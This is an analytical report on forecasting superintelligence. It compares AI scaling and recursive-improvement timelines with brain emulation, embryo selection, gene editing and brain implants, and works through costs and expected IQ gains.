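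Rising research difficulty may slow AI researchers less than it slowed human ones. Keeping chips improving at their historical rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers at the same cost after about 15 months. This calculation covers only the thinking part of research. The AI researchers would still have to wait for experiments to finish and for factories to make chips.

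Recursive improvement would also require knowing whether each new system was better than the last, including at things people can no longer judge. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem. A proof checker largely solves it for mathematics, and automated tests partly solve it for code. Nothing similar exists for deciding which research question is worth a year's work, so recursive improvement could be fast in some fields and stay slow in others.

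Only scaling has enough past data for forecasters to fit a statistical model. Researchers have measured computing power, training data and performance across many AI systems for more than a decade. Paradigm shifts are rare and each differs from the last, so forecasters have no trend to extrapolate. Recursive improvement has barely begun, so it also provides too little data.

Anthropic's two measurements fit very different forecasts equally well. If we take February's share as exactly 1% and August's as 26%, a straight line through those points reaches 90% in late 2027, an S-shaped (logistic) curve reaches it in early 2027, and a curve that levels off at 30% never does. More measurements would help rule some of these out, but nobody has them from earlier decades.

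### Current timelines

Sarma and colleagues review the main ways of forecasting AGI. Every method they cover has moved towards earlier dates.

| Forecast | Earlier central date | Later central date |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers: machines outperform humans at every task | 2060 (2022 survey) | 2047 (2023 survey) |
| AI researchers: full automation of labour | 2164 (2022 survey) | 2116 (2023 survey) |
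| Metaculus, a forecasting platform: AGI | About 2070 (in 2020) | About 2033 (in early 2026) |
| Models comparing AI's computing power with the brain's | About 2050 (in 2020) | About 2030 (with newer trends) |

The first two rows come from the same surveys. Machines that outperform humans at every task could presumably do every job, yet the researchers surveyed put full automation 69 years after such machines. Some of that gap may reflect the time needed to put AI to use. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is widely deployed, and when it transforms society. Someone who expects AGI by 2030 therefore need not disagree with an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045. But framing the same definition differently can also shift the answers by ten to fifteen years. Metaculus questions need criteria that someone can check, which tends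 to make the target easier and the forecast date earlier.

Each method has other weaknesses. People have tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead regardless of when they were asked, although the evidence for this is limited. The 2023 survey's estimate of 2047, 24 years ahead, fits this pattern. The brain-based models depend on estimates of the brain's computing power that vary by orders of magnitude. Sarma and colleagues think the shared movement towards earlier dates strengthens the evidence for them. It is probably weaker evidence than it would be if the four methods were independent, because surveyed researchers, platform forecasters and modellers all react to the same new AI systems.

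These figures also predate most of 2026. In a 2025 survey, experts estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem (one of seven famous problems with a million-dollar prize) by 2040. One quarter gave 81%, and another quarter only 30%. The Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, was proved about a year later.

Another method measures software tasks by how long they take a human professional, and tracks the task length at which AI agents succeed 50% of the time. This length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 and reached nearly five hours in a December 2025 evaluation. At that rate, it would reach a 40-hour working week after three more doublings, in the second half of 2027. Sarma and colleagues note that a faster recent trend would reach that length by late 2026 or early 2027. Fable 5.2's operating system is some evidence for the faster trend, but one successful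 project that a company chose to publicise is much weaker evidence than a measured 50% success rate.

Commentators' forecasts have also changed. In October, Zvi wrote in *AI #190* that timelines to recursive self-improvement were shrinking into 2027. In November, he thought superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continued, but added that they might not.

Given this year's progress, 2047 looks too late for AI that matches experts at most computer work, and a central estimate before 2030 seems easier to defend. The case for an earlier full-automation date is weaker, because AI still fails most freelance projects and much labour is physical.

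The table gives no dates for superintelligence. Estimating one requires adding the time from AGI to superintelligence, which depends mostly on recursive improvement. In one model that Sarma and colleagues review, AI could go from slightly speeding up research to fully replacing human researchers within a few years, because even partial automation speeds up the rest. But the model's results depend heavily on guesses about how quickly AI can take over research tasks. A forecast for superintelligence therefore needs a much wider range than one for AGI. It could reasonably run from the late 2020s, if automated research accelerates quickly, to the 2050s or later, if the current paradigm stalls.

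### Whether to split inside the route

The three pathways meet the criteria for separate analysis that matter most to a forecaster, because they depend on different inputs and show different signs of progress. Scaling depends on money, chips and energy, paradigm shifts depend on new ideas, and recursive improvement depends on how much research AI can do and how well anyone can evaluate the results.

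The split also changes the expected date of AGI by decades. Sarma and colleagues describe "scaling maximalists", who expect AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s, and "paradigm shift advocates", who expect it anywhere from the 2030s to the 2050s or later. Both groups are forecasting machine intelligence, so a forecaster who treats it as one route averages over the most important disagreement.

An example with invented numbers compares adding other routes to a forecast with splitting the machine intelligence estimate into cases. Suppose a forecaster gives machine intelligence a 60% chance of producing superintelligence by some date, and all other routes together a 2% chance. If the two are independent, including the other routes raises the total only to 60.8%. Now suppose the 60% averages two equally likely cases, 85% if the automation of AI research continues quickly and 35% if it stalls.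 Splitting the estimate this way leaves it at 60%, but the forecaster can now see that evidence about automation matters and could move the estimate by 25 points in either direction.

The pathways make more sense as conditions within a single estimate than as three more entries in the list of routes. For example, a forecaster could estimate how likely superintelligence is if scaling stalls and no new paradigm appears within five years. Listing the pathways as separate routes would repeat the double counting of companies staffed by AI agents. Genewein and colleagues expect progress on one pathway to boost the others, and they think several will probably advance at once.

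For a forecast covering the next decade, distinguishing between paths within machine intelligence now seems to matter more than distinguishing machine intelligence from the other routes. This could change if governments or companies deliberately slowed AI development, which Genewein and colleagues list as a possible bottleneck. A strict limit on large training runs would hold back scaling and probably recursive improvement, but barely affect brain scanning and embryo selection. The small probabilities on the other routes would then make up a much larger share of the remaining probability of superintelligence.

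## Assessing the brain emulation route

People who build emulations copy an intelligent design that already works, so they have to measure the brain rather than invent a design. The forecast for this route therefore depends mostly on microscopes, laboratory animals and funding.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) takes its definition of emulation from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. An emulation produces the same outputs as a brain through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail, whereas a simulation can produce them by any means. A language model trained on someone's diary would be a simulation. If asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make something up, while a true emulation would either have the memory or report that it had none.

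### From a dead brain to a running one

The work starts with preserving and scanning the brain. Scanning destroys it, so researchers must record any activity they need while the animal is alive. They then fix the brain with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. The images show individual synapses, the contacts through which neurons signal to each other. In expansion microscopy, researchers instead soak the tissue in a gel that swells to as much as twenty times its original width, which makes the synapses visible under a light microscope. Expansion also lets them stain particular proteins, whereas electron microscope images show a synapse's shape but very little of its chemistry.

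Next, software traces each neuron through the images to produce a wiring diagram, called a connectome. The software sometimes cuts one neuron in two or joins two into one, and people have to correct these errors. In a cubic millimetre of human cortex, experts spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron. At that rate, the brain's 86 billion neurons would take about 300 billion hours, or 150 million years of full-time work. Schons reports in *Building Brains on a Computer* that Google's tracing tool PATHFINDER cuts human proofreading about 80-fold, which would still leave nearly 2 million working years. Many experts still expect automation to solve proofreading soon. That seems likely, because researchers can train the software on a growing number of corrected neurons.

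A connectome is not enough to emulate a brain, because it shows which neurons connect but not how strongly or quickly each one responds. The usual example is the worm *C. elegans*, which has only about 300 neurons. Researchers have had its connectome since 1986, yet nobody has emulated it. When one team stimulated neurons and measured the responses across 23,433 pairs, signals often travelled differently from what researchers would expect from the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals outside their synapses. Schons adds that the worm is unusually hard to record because it twists and swings its head as it crawls. This explains some of the delay.

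Researchers therefore need recordings of living neurons as well, and nobody has yet recorded nearly all of any animal's neurons at once. In a mouse or human brain, light scatters too much for current methods to reach the deeper regions. For large brains, researchers plan to learn from small animals how a neuron's structure and chemistry predict its behaviour, then apply what they learn to a scanned mammal brain. Encouragingly, the size of a synapse in mouse cortex reliably predicts its strength.

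Once researchers have set the model's parameters, they run it, preferably with a simulated body that supplies sensations and carries out movements, and then check it against the animal. In one benchmark, ZAPBench, a model receives ten seconds of activity from more than 70,000 neurons in a young zebrafish and must predict the next thirty. Researchers can also test whether the model behaves like the animal in unfamiliar surroundings, or responds in the same way when they switch off particular neurons. These tests are harder to pass by accident than predicting ordinary activity, which many different parameter settings can reproduce. Even a good emulation will drift from the original as small errors build up, so a reasonable standard is that it should differ from the animal no more than the animal differs from itself between trials.

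### Progress from worm to human

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Largest recordings of single neurons | What models do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | About 300 | About ten complete maps | About half the neurons | Crawl towards a chemical, using 136 neurons |
| Young zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain scanned, proofreading under way | About 80% of the brain, roughly once a second | Predict activity some seconds ahead; hold position in moving water |
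| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Complete maps of both sexes | Much of the brain, but deep neurons blur together | Reproduce feeding and grooming circuits |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | About 1 million | Simulate the cortex with estimated wiring |
| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, about a millionth of the brain | About 100 from a single probe | Simulate simplified neurons with wiring estimated from brain scans |

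The most striking results of 2026 come from work on the fruit fly. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes a complete map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, the largest connectome finished so far. The nerve cord links the brain to the muscles, so including it means modellers have to guess less about how brain activity becomes movement.

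In March, the startup Eon Systems showed a virtual fly that walked, cleaned its head, turned towards a smell and ate. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the brain model came from a 2024 paper by Philip Shiu and colleagues, and Eon's contribution was to connect it to a body. Of the 2024 model's 164 experimental predictions about feeding and grooming, 91% were correct, with only one fitted parameter. But Троицкий вариант — Наука's *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026) points out that only the pattern and number of connections were measured. Another model predicted which chemical each synapse uses, and the modellers gave every neuron the same threshold and timing.

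This is good evidence that wiring alone explains some simple reflexes, and much weaker evidence that anyone has copied a fly. Whether the model even counts as a whole brain depends on the definition. It covers about 91% of the brain's neurons, which passes the 90% threshold in Zanichelli and colleagues' full report but fails the 95% threshold in the online version, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*. (Shiu is also an author of the report and holds shares in Eon, as the online version discloses.)

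Simulations of mammalian brains have grown large without becoming much more faithful. *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic*, from SciTechDaily, describes a mouse cortex of nearly 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses run on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. A Chinese team worked at human scale, simulating 86 billion simplified neurons on about 14,000 chips, 65 to 119 times slower than real time. The team estimated the wiring from scans far too coarse to show single cells.

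Stanford researchers have also announced plans for a "digital twin" of the human brain. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that they will train it on data collected over five years, and that questions remain about its feasibility and usefulness. A twin that learned only to match recordings would be a simulation rather than an emulation, however accurate.

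### Learning over hours and days

Brains change at several speeds, and researchers understand the slow changes least. Neurons respond to signals within milliseconds, following equations that experiments have tested for decades. A synapse that has just been active becomes weaker or stronger for up to a few seconds, and simple models fit this well. Over minutes and hours, synapses change strength more permanently. Over days and weeks, neurons grow new synapses and remove old ones. These slower changes depend on proteins, genes, hormones and sleep.

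To learn the rules by which experience changes synapses, a researcher would ideally examine the same synapse in detail before and after an experience. The methods that show enough detail destroy the tissue, so a researcher can use them only once on each synapse. Neurons grown in a dish are easier to study repeatedly, but they live under artificial conditions, and a rule that fits them may not hold in the brain of an animal that moves around and sleeps.

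Nobody knows how many experiments this would take. At up to $100 each, a million measurements would cost roughly $100 million. A hundred million measurements would probably cost $5 billion to $10 billion even with economies of scale, which may be more than scanning the brain would cost.

Most current models avoid the problem by freezing their synapses. A frozen emulation might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it couldn't form lasting memories. Zanichelli and colleagues leave long-term learning out of their hardware estimates, and the online version does not list it among the requirements for a "minimal" emulation. Schons includes it among the parts any viable emulation needs. Schons's standard is the relevant one for forecasting superintelligence, because a researcher who forgot every conversation would make little progress.

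Slightly wrong rules might also be hard to notice. Drugs such as benzodiazepines can impair memory formation in people who still talk normally. An emulation with a similar fault could pass an hour-long interview and then drift into a different personality over the following weeks.

Researchers have made some progress. Januszewski and Jain describe a 2026 study that combined a connectome with other data to explain how part of the elephantnose fish's hindbrain learns to predict sensory signals. They call the result the most complete mechanistic model of learning in a vertebrate brain to date, though it covers only one circuit.

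### What a scan would cost

Suppose twenty electron microscopes could scan a mouse brain in four years. That is 80 microscope-years. A human brain has about 1.2 million cubic millimetres of tissue and a mouse brain about 500, so the human brain is 2,400 times larger:

$$80 \times 2{,}400 = 192{,}000 \text{ microscope-years.}$$

This is probably optimistic for current equipment. Zanichelli and colleagues think imaging a mouse brain would take 40 to 50 of today's fast electron microscopes five years, which scales up to roughly half a million microscope-years for a human brain.

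Expansion microscopy could be much cheaper. In one demonstration, researchers expanded mouse cortex about 16-fold and imaged 0.001 cubic millimetres of original tissue in 6.5 hours. At that rate, one microscope running all year would image about 1.35 cubic millimetres, so a human brain would take nearly 900,000 microscope-years. But another expansion system records 946 million image points per second, compared with 17 million in that demonstration. If the faster optics worked at the finer resolution, the total would fall about 56-fold, to 16,000 microscope-years.

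These faster microscopes cost $175,000 to $250,000 each, so buying enough to finish in one year would cost $2.8 billion to $4 billion. A human scan by electron microscopy would cost roughly $100 billion.

The lower figure assumes that the best features of two systems can be combined, which nobody has yet done. The faster system currently produces images too coarse to trace every neuron. Researchers may also need several rounds of staining to identify enough proteins, and four rounds would raise the total to about 64,000 microscope-years. If they discovered afterwards that they had stained for the wrong proteins, they would have to start again with another brain.

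### What an emulation would cost to run

Hardware estimates depend on how much biological detail matters, which nobody knows. One set of assumptions for a fairly detailed human emulation goes as follows:

- The brain has 170 trillion synapses.
- Each synapse needs about 20 bytes of memory, including what it needs for learning.
- The program can leave out the weakest half of the synapses without harming the emulation.
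- The program updates a synapse only when a signal reaches it, which saves most of the calculation.

Storing the remaining synapses would take 1.7 million gigabytes. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, holds 80 gigabytes, so one emulation would need about 20,000 of them. Projections based on chip production put the world's AI computing power at about 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. That would be enough for about 2,000 emulated people if all of it ran emulations, or 20 if 1% of it did.

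| Change to the assumptions | Chips per emulation | Emulations on 40 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| The program has to keep every synapse | 40,000 | 1,000 |
| The brain has 1,000 trillion synapses | About 120,000 | About 330 |
| The program updates every synapse 10,000 times a second | 400,000 to 1 million | 40 to 100 |

The third row uses the top of Zanichelli and colleagues' range for the number of synapses. Nobody has used a detailed brain model to test the assumption that half of them can be left out. Schons also estimates 20,000 chips for a human brain, but assumes the simplest possible neurons, so the match is weak confirmation. Better chips or simpler models would lower all these figures.

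At $2 per chip-hour, an emulation would cost $40,000 an hour. It might run at up to five times human speed, which would bring the price down to $8,000 per hour of thought, or 40 times the cost of a professional who earns $200 an hour.

### How an emulation could become superintelligent

An accurate emulation of a human would be about as intelligent as that human. To go beyond that level, its owners would have to run it faster, copy it or change it.

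Current chips limit how fast an emulation could run. An emulation has to recalculate its neurons about every 0.1 milliseconds of brain time. With 20,000 chips, each chip handles about 4.3 million neurons and needs roughly 11 microseconds per step, slightly more than the 10 microseconds available at ten times human speed. Bostrom's emulation running ten thousand times faster than a person would have 10 nanoseconds per step, in which light travels three metres. Chips spread across a large hall could not exchange signals in that time. Signals between distant parts of the emulated brain could take a little longer than one step, because real nerve signals are slow, but such speeds would still require very different hardware.

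Copying would be more promising if chips were plentiful. A company could train one emulated researcher for years and then start a thousand trained copies. But to pass the organisational test by doing in one year what 30,000 experts do in ten, the company would need 60,000 emulations running at five times human speed. These would need 1.2 billion chips, 30 times the projected stock for the end of 2026. If the stock grew 2.5-fold a year, it would reach that size in just under four years, though AI companies would want the chips too.

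Modifying the emulation is the most direct way to a better kind of mind, but the results are the hardest to predict. Researchers could add neurons, enlarge working memory or connect the emulation to other software. They could also reset it after a failed experiment, which they cannot do with a living person. But even drugs that alter a few kinds of receptor change how people feel and learn, and making someone much cleverer would be a far larger change. Researchers might instead train a simpler network to imitate the emulation. This could take hundreds of times less computing power to run, but they would need to show that the network still behaved like the emulation over months.

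Schons also expects the first emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to combine data from many individuals. A generic brain would not have a mathematician's knowledge or a trusted person's values. It might need something like an education, which again depends on getting the learning rules right.

### Dates, and whether AGI comes first

Schons expects a well-validated emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's, in three to eight years. If that succeeds, Schons's optimistic estimate is a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. Schons says that both could easily cost ten times more, and that the mouse could take another ten years and the human another 20 to 50, which would delay a human emulation to as late as the late 2090s.

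Eon plans to emulate a mouse within two years of its March announcement. But a US government programme aims to scan only about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028. Unless someone scans the rest much sooner, Eon will have to estimate most of the wiring, and the result will be a simulation rather than an emulation.

AGI will very probably arrive before human brain emulation. A central estimate before 2030 puts AGI nearly twenty years ahead of Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation, and even the 2047 date from the 2023 survey of AI researchers is no later than Schons's. Emulation is also a tiny field, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on it.

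More money would speed up brain emulation. Schons thinks about $100 million could turn scattered research on small brains into an industrial pipeline. Even tens of billions for a human emulation is small next to what the largest technology companies invest in AI every year. With funding on that scale, laboratories could scan several mice at once and build microscopes years earlier. They would still have to find the learning rules and get a mouse emulation working before they attempted a human one. A large programme might bring the mouse emulation forward to the early 2030s, but it seems unlikely to deliver a human emulation before AGI unless AI progress stalls.

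AI can already trace neurons, and it could design experiments and write better models. Schons doubts that these gains will multiply across a process with dozens of sequential steps, many of which involve handling tissue. This is a strong objection to expecting an emulation next year, but a weaker one to expecting it soon after AGI, because millions of capable AI researchers could remove nearly all the delays caused by a shortage of people and ideas.

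Even with AGI, the physical steps would take time. Neurons grown for experiments take one to three months to mature. Preparing a brain chemically takes several weeks, and testing the whole process on mice would take at least several months. A human scan would then take a year with 16,000 of the improved microscopes, or three months with 64,000. If everything worked the first time, getting from AGI to a human emulation might take as little as six months. A year or more is much more realistic, and a cautious team might spend longer testing on monkeys.

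The date of emulation therefore depends on the date of AGI. If AGI arrives in 2030 and its owners want emulations, emulation could arrive well before the late 2040s. The owners may not want them, since AI would probably do the same work more cheaply. If AI stalls, Schons's dates become more relevant, and emulation has a real chance of coming first. A deliberate halt to AI would improve that chance only if neuroscientists could keep using the AI tools they now depend on to trace neurons and fit their models.

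A forecaster should watch for a finished scan of a whole mouse brain, and for a model of any animal that correctly predicts what happens when researchers switch off neurons that were never switched off in the data used to build it. It would be even more informative if an emulated fly or fish learned something over several days and then behaved like a living animal given the same training.

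## Assessing genetic enhancement and brain implants

Genetic enhancement and brain-computer interfaces both start from living people, so researchers don't have to design a mind or copy one. But biology limits both approaches, because a child takes about twenty years to grow up and electrodes damage the tissue they enter. Genetic enhancement is easier to quantify, since companies already sell a simple version of it and one has published figures that anyone can check.

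### What a polygenic score measures

Thousands of common genetic variants each have a tiny effect on intelligence. Researchers find them by comparing the genomes and test results of hundreds of thousands of people. A polygenic score adds up the variants in one person's genome, each weighted by its estimated effect.

Researchers usually judge a polygenic score by the share of a trait's variance that it explains. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) used a score that explained 4.3% of the variance in intelligence among young Greek men. The correlation between score and trait is the square root of that share, here about 0.21.

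A genetic score that predicts a trait well among strangers often predicts it less well among siblings. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*, a plain-language account of the same research, explains that such scores partly reflect ancestry and the home environment that parents with certain genes tend to create, both of which siblings share. Embryos from the same parents are siblings, so only the score's accuracy among siblings matters to parents choosing between them.

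The American startup Nucleus Genomics, which ranks embryos that a couple has produced through in vitro fertilisation (IVF), announced a new set of models, Vitruvian, in September 2026. According to the news site Freedom Bunker, the company's whitepaper describes its latest intelligence score, which was built on data from about 500,000 people and tested on about 40,000 siblings. The score explains about 19% of the variance between siblings, after a correction for the unreliability of the test they took, so the correlation is √0.19, or about 0.44.

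### The gain from choosing the top embryo

The expected gain is the product of three numbers:

$$\text{gain} = E_n \times r \times s$$

$E_n$ is how far the best of $n$ embryos lies above the average one, in standard deviations of the score. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Among siblings, $r$ is the correlation between score and trait, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the trait. IQ tests have a standard deviation of 15 in the population, and siblings' IQs correlate at roughly 0.5, which leaves about half the variance within families. So for IQ, $s$ is 15 × √0.5, or about 10.6 points.

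The correlation belongs in the formula because parents select on the score and hope for the trait. If $r$ were 1, the best of ten would gain the full 1.54 × 10.6 = 16 points. If $r$ were 0, the parents would be choosing at random. With Nucleus's score,

$$1.54 \times 0.44 \times 10.6 \approx 7.2 \text{ points.}$$

| Embryos | $E_n$ | Gain over an average embryo | Gap between top and bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
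| 2 | 0.56 | 2.6 | 5.3 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 5.4 | 10.8 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.2 | 14.4 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 11.7 | 23.4 |

Nucleus advertised 14 points, which is the expected gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of ten embryos, shown in the last column of the table. Without the test, parents would on average get an embryo with an average score, so the benefit to them is the gap between the best embryo and the average. Because a bell curve is symmetrical, that is half the advertised figure, or 7 points. The whitepaper also gives the 7-point figure, and its gaps of 14.3 points for ten embryos and 10.8 for five agree closely with the formula.

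Karavani and colleagues estimated in 2019 that embryo selection would gain about 3 IQ points with ten embryos and about 2.5 with five. The calculation method has hardly changed since. They predicted that a score explaining four times as much variance would double the gain, because the gain grows with the square root of the variance explained. Nucleus's score explains about 4.4 times as much variance as theirs, and its gain is a little more than double.

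Better scores help more than extra embryos. A hundred embryos would give only about 1.6 times the gain of ten, and a typical IVF cycle yields about five, some of which never lead to a birth. If the best of ten fails and the parents use the second best, the expected gain falls from 7.2 IQ points to 4.7. It also falls if the parents care about anything besides intelligence. If they give equal weight to a second, unrelated trait that the company can predict equally well, the expected gain is about 5 points instead of 7.

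Embryo selection can raise intelligence only so far because common genetic variants explain only part of its variation, and researchers disagree about how large that part is. *Embryo selection* (Branwen, 2016) puts it at a third or more, which gives a maximum gain of about 9 IQ points from ten embryos. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, by the geneticist Sasha Gusev, uses an estimate of 14% from a large study of siblings, which gives a maximum of about 6 points. Branwen's higher figure may include some effects of family environment, which comparisons between siblings remove.

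Nucleus's 19% is above Gusev's supposed maximum. Some of this conflict may come from the company's correction for test reliability. If, for illustration, 65% of the variance in test results reflects real ability and the rest is noise, then a score that explains 19% of the variance in real ability explains about 12% of the variance in test results, just under Gusev's limit. Nucleus would still need to have captured nearly all the variance that limit allows, yet it says its score captures only about 62% of the common genetic variance. Outside researchers would need to test the score on other families to settle this. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* reports that a rival company, Herasight, offers a predictor worth 6 to 9 points, so Nucleus's claim is at least not unusual in the industry.

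### Objections from the watchdog and the doctors

The National Advertising Division, which reviews advertising for the American industry, recommended in September 2026 that Nucleus stop implying its service can accurately predict which embryo will be smartest. MeteoWeb's *Selezione genetica degli embrioni per quoziente intellettivo* (2026) reports that the division's reviewers held that an average benefit in large groups doesn't show that a test can reliably rank four or five real embryos. Nucleus disagreed and said it would appeal.

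The reviewers are right that a company can predict the average gain correctly and still be wrong to say that it can identify the cleverest embryo. This follows from the company's own numbers. If a score explains 19% of the variance among siblings, the selected child's IQ would still have a 95% range of roughly 19 points either side of the prediction. The top-scoring embryo of ten would have nearly a one in four chance of growing up to score below the average that the parents could have expected without selection. Karavani and colleagues tested this kind of ranking for height in 28 large families whose children had grown up. Their score explained about 24% of the variance in height, more than Nucleus's does for intelligence, yet the top-scoring child was the tallest in only about a quarter of the families.

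The American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM), the main professional body for US fertility doctors, objects more broadly. Its *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2025) recommends that clinics not offer polygenic screening at all outside supervised research. Most of the data behind the scores come from adults of Western European origin, and nobody can know for decades how well an embryo's score predicts its adult life. Many couples also have too few embryos for a ranking to matter. ASRM warned in an accompanying statement that the technology could mislead patients into believing the scores can determine more than they do.

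The opinion analyses disease risk and rules selection for intelligence out of reproductive medicine without assessing it. Its finding that scores explain only 5 to 10% of clinical variation therefore doesn't refute Nucleus's figure of 19%. Its point about pleiotropy (one gene can affect several traits) does apply to intelligence. Carmi Lab notes that variants associated with higher IQ also tend to go with a higher risk of anorexia and autism.

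Many patients may choose embryo testing before doctors agree on it. A patient interviewed in CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* paid Nucleus about $10,000, mainly in the hope of having a healthy child. Her clinic's doctor said that most patients who learn about the testing want it.

This dispute matters a great deal to parents, but it has little effect on forecasts of superintelligence. Even if Nucleus is right about everything, its customers' children will have an average IQ of 107 instead of 100.

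### Selecting again and again

Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, concluded that ordinary embryo selection would probably not have drastic effects within 50 years. But they described a way to repeat it without waiting for anyone to grow up, which researchers call iterated embryo selection:

1. Read the genomes of a batch of embryos and pick those with the highest scores.
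2. Take stem cells from them and turn these into eggs and sperm.
3. Combine eggs and sperm from different selected embryos to make a new batch.
4. Repeat until the genetic changes are large enough, then let a final embryo develop into a child.

Each cycle might take six months or less, so ten generations of selection could fit into five years. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that choosing the best of ten embryos once would gain about 11.5 IQ points. Their estimate is higher than Nucleus's because they assumed much better knowledge of the genetics. Ten rounds would give at most 130 points, and probably fewer because returns diminish.

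With Nucleus's score, 15 rounds at 7 points each would add 105 points in seven or eight years. The real total would be lower. Each round of selection leaves less genetic variation to select from, unless the cells come from many unrelated families. The score also relies partly on markers that don't affect intelligence themselves but sit near variants that do. Each round of reproduction reshuffles the chromosomes and separates some markers from those variants, making the score less accurate. Researchers would have to update it, but they couldn't measure the intelligence of embryos that never became people.

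No one knows whether the genetic effects would keep adding up so far outside the normal human range. Plant breeding gives some reason to think they could. An experiment in Illinois that began in 1896 raised the oil content of maize roughly fourfold, far beyond anything in the original plants. But breeders can discard any plant that turns out badly, and chickens bred for fast growth often have weak legs and hearts.

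All of this depends on step 2. According to EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection*, the main technical obstacle seems to be making eggs and sperm from embryonic stem cells. Researchers have bred healthy mice this way but have not yet done the same with human cells.

### Editing embryos

Editing could add genetic variants that neither parent has, whereas selection can only choose among those the parents carry. An enzyme system such as CRISPR cuts the DNA at a chosen place, and the cell repairs the cut with a changed sequence. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from edited embryos, so the basic step is possible in people. He Jiankui had targeted only a single gene, which is linked to HIV infection.

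Raising intelligence would take far more edits. If the average useful edit added 0.2 IQ points (an invented figure), an embryo would need 36 edits to match the gain from choosing the best of ten embryos, and 525 to gain 105 points. Each edit risks damaging the DNA elsewhere. If the embryo has already begun to divide, the edit may also reach only some of its cells.

Selection can use any genetic marker that is inherited with a useful variant. Changing only the marker achieves nothing, so editing requires knowing which variants cause the effect. A genetic score good enough for selection may therefore be much less useful for editing.

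Editing stem cells in a dish would be safer. A laboratory could edit a few places at a time, grow many copies, read their genomes and keep only the ones without errors. But the laboratory would then have to turn a stem cell into a healthy embryo, which is nearly the same problem that holds back repeated selection.

### Seven standard deviations

The mathematician and AI safety researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (2024) has set the most ambitious target for this route. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, he wants many people who are seven standard deviations above the mean in cognitive ability. That is equivalent to an IQ of 205, although no test can measure such a score. Only about one person in a trillion would reach this level naturally, so probably nobody alive does. He chose this target because he thinks humanity needs such people to survive the creation of AGI.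 A later section discusses whether abler humans would make AI safer.

He expects changes to the germline, the DNA that a child is born with, to be the method that works. His calculation resembles the formula for embryo selection. Existing polygenic scores explain more than 12% of the variance in IQ, so their correlation with IQ is at least a third. If a laboratory can raise the score by ten standard deviations, ability would rise by about 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 IQ points.

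That is less than half the target of 105 points, or seven standard deviations. For a ten standard deviation increase in the score to raise intelligence by that much, the correlation between them would have to be 0.7, and the score would have to explain 49% of the variance in intelligence. This is above even Branwen's estimates of what common variants can explain. With a weaker correlation of 0.44, a laboratory would have to raise the score by about 16 standard deviations, which is even further beyond the range where anyone has tested whether the score still works. A gain of 50 points looks much more defensible as a goal than 105, although it would still give an average embryo a level of intelligence found in fewer than one in a thousand people.

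Another worry is that if it were easy to make us cleverer, evolution would already have done it. Benson-Tilsen calls this Algernon's law and replies that our circumstances have changed. A brain that used more energy would have been a serious handicap when food was scarce, but now its owner would only need to eat slightly more. This reply works for energy but less well for side effects such as mental illness, which are no easier to live with than they used to be.

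Benson-Tilsen thinks the main bottleneck is the cells' epigenetic state, meaning the chemical marks that control which genes are active. Sperm and eggs have particular patterns of marks that an embryo needs to develop. For some genes, for example, only the copy inherited from the father should be active. A stem cell that has spent months in a dish may have an excellent genome but the wrong marks, and a child made from it could be seriously ill or never be born. Nobody fully understands which marks are needed or how to restore them. Some methods might avoid part of the problem by assembling a genome from the chromosomes of natural sperm and eggs, which already have the right marks.

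The children would then have to grow up. Suppose, with invented dates, that AGI arrives in 2030 and helps biologists solve the epigenetic problem by 2032. The first enhanced children might be born in 2033 and start doing research in their early twenties, around 2055. A careful society would also wait to see whether the first few children were healthy before it allowed thousands more. Benson-Tilsen acknowledged the delay in 2024 and said "we probably have time", but AI progress since then has made this much harder to believe.

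Editing genes in adult brains would avoid the wait. Benson-Tilsen optimistically puts the maximum gain at two or three standard deviations (30 to 45 IQ points), because many of the relevant genes act during childhood and the edits would reach only some of the cells. Nobody yet has a safe way to deliver hundreds of edits to billions of neurons.

### How implants connect to the brain

A brain implant picks up the voltages that neurons produce when they fire, and some implants also deliver current to make neurons fire. Engineers describe implants by channel count, the number of separate points at which they can read or write. Bandwidth is the amount of information that gets through per second. More channels usually mean more bandwidth, but neighbouring electrodes may pick up nearly the same signal, and the software that interprets the signals, called a decoder, may fail to use much of the information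 it receives.

Benson-Tilsen estimates that current implants provide fewer than 10,000 connections, and that a major effect on problem-solving would probably require more than a million. An implant with about 1,000 channels would need ten doublings to reach a million, which would take 30 years at a hypothetical rate of one doubling every three years.

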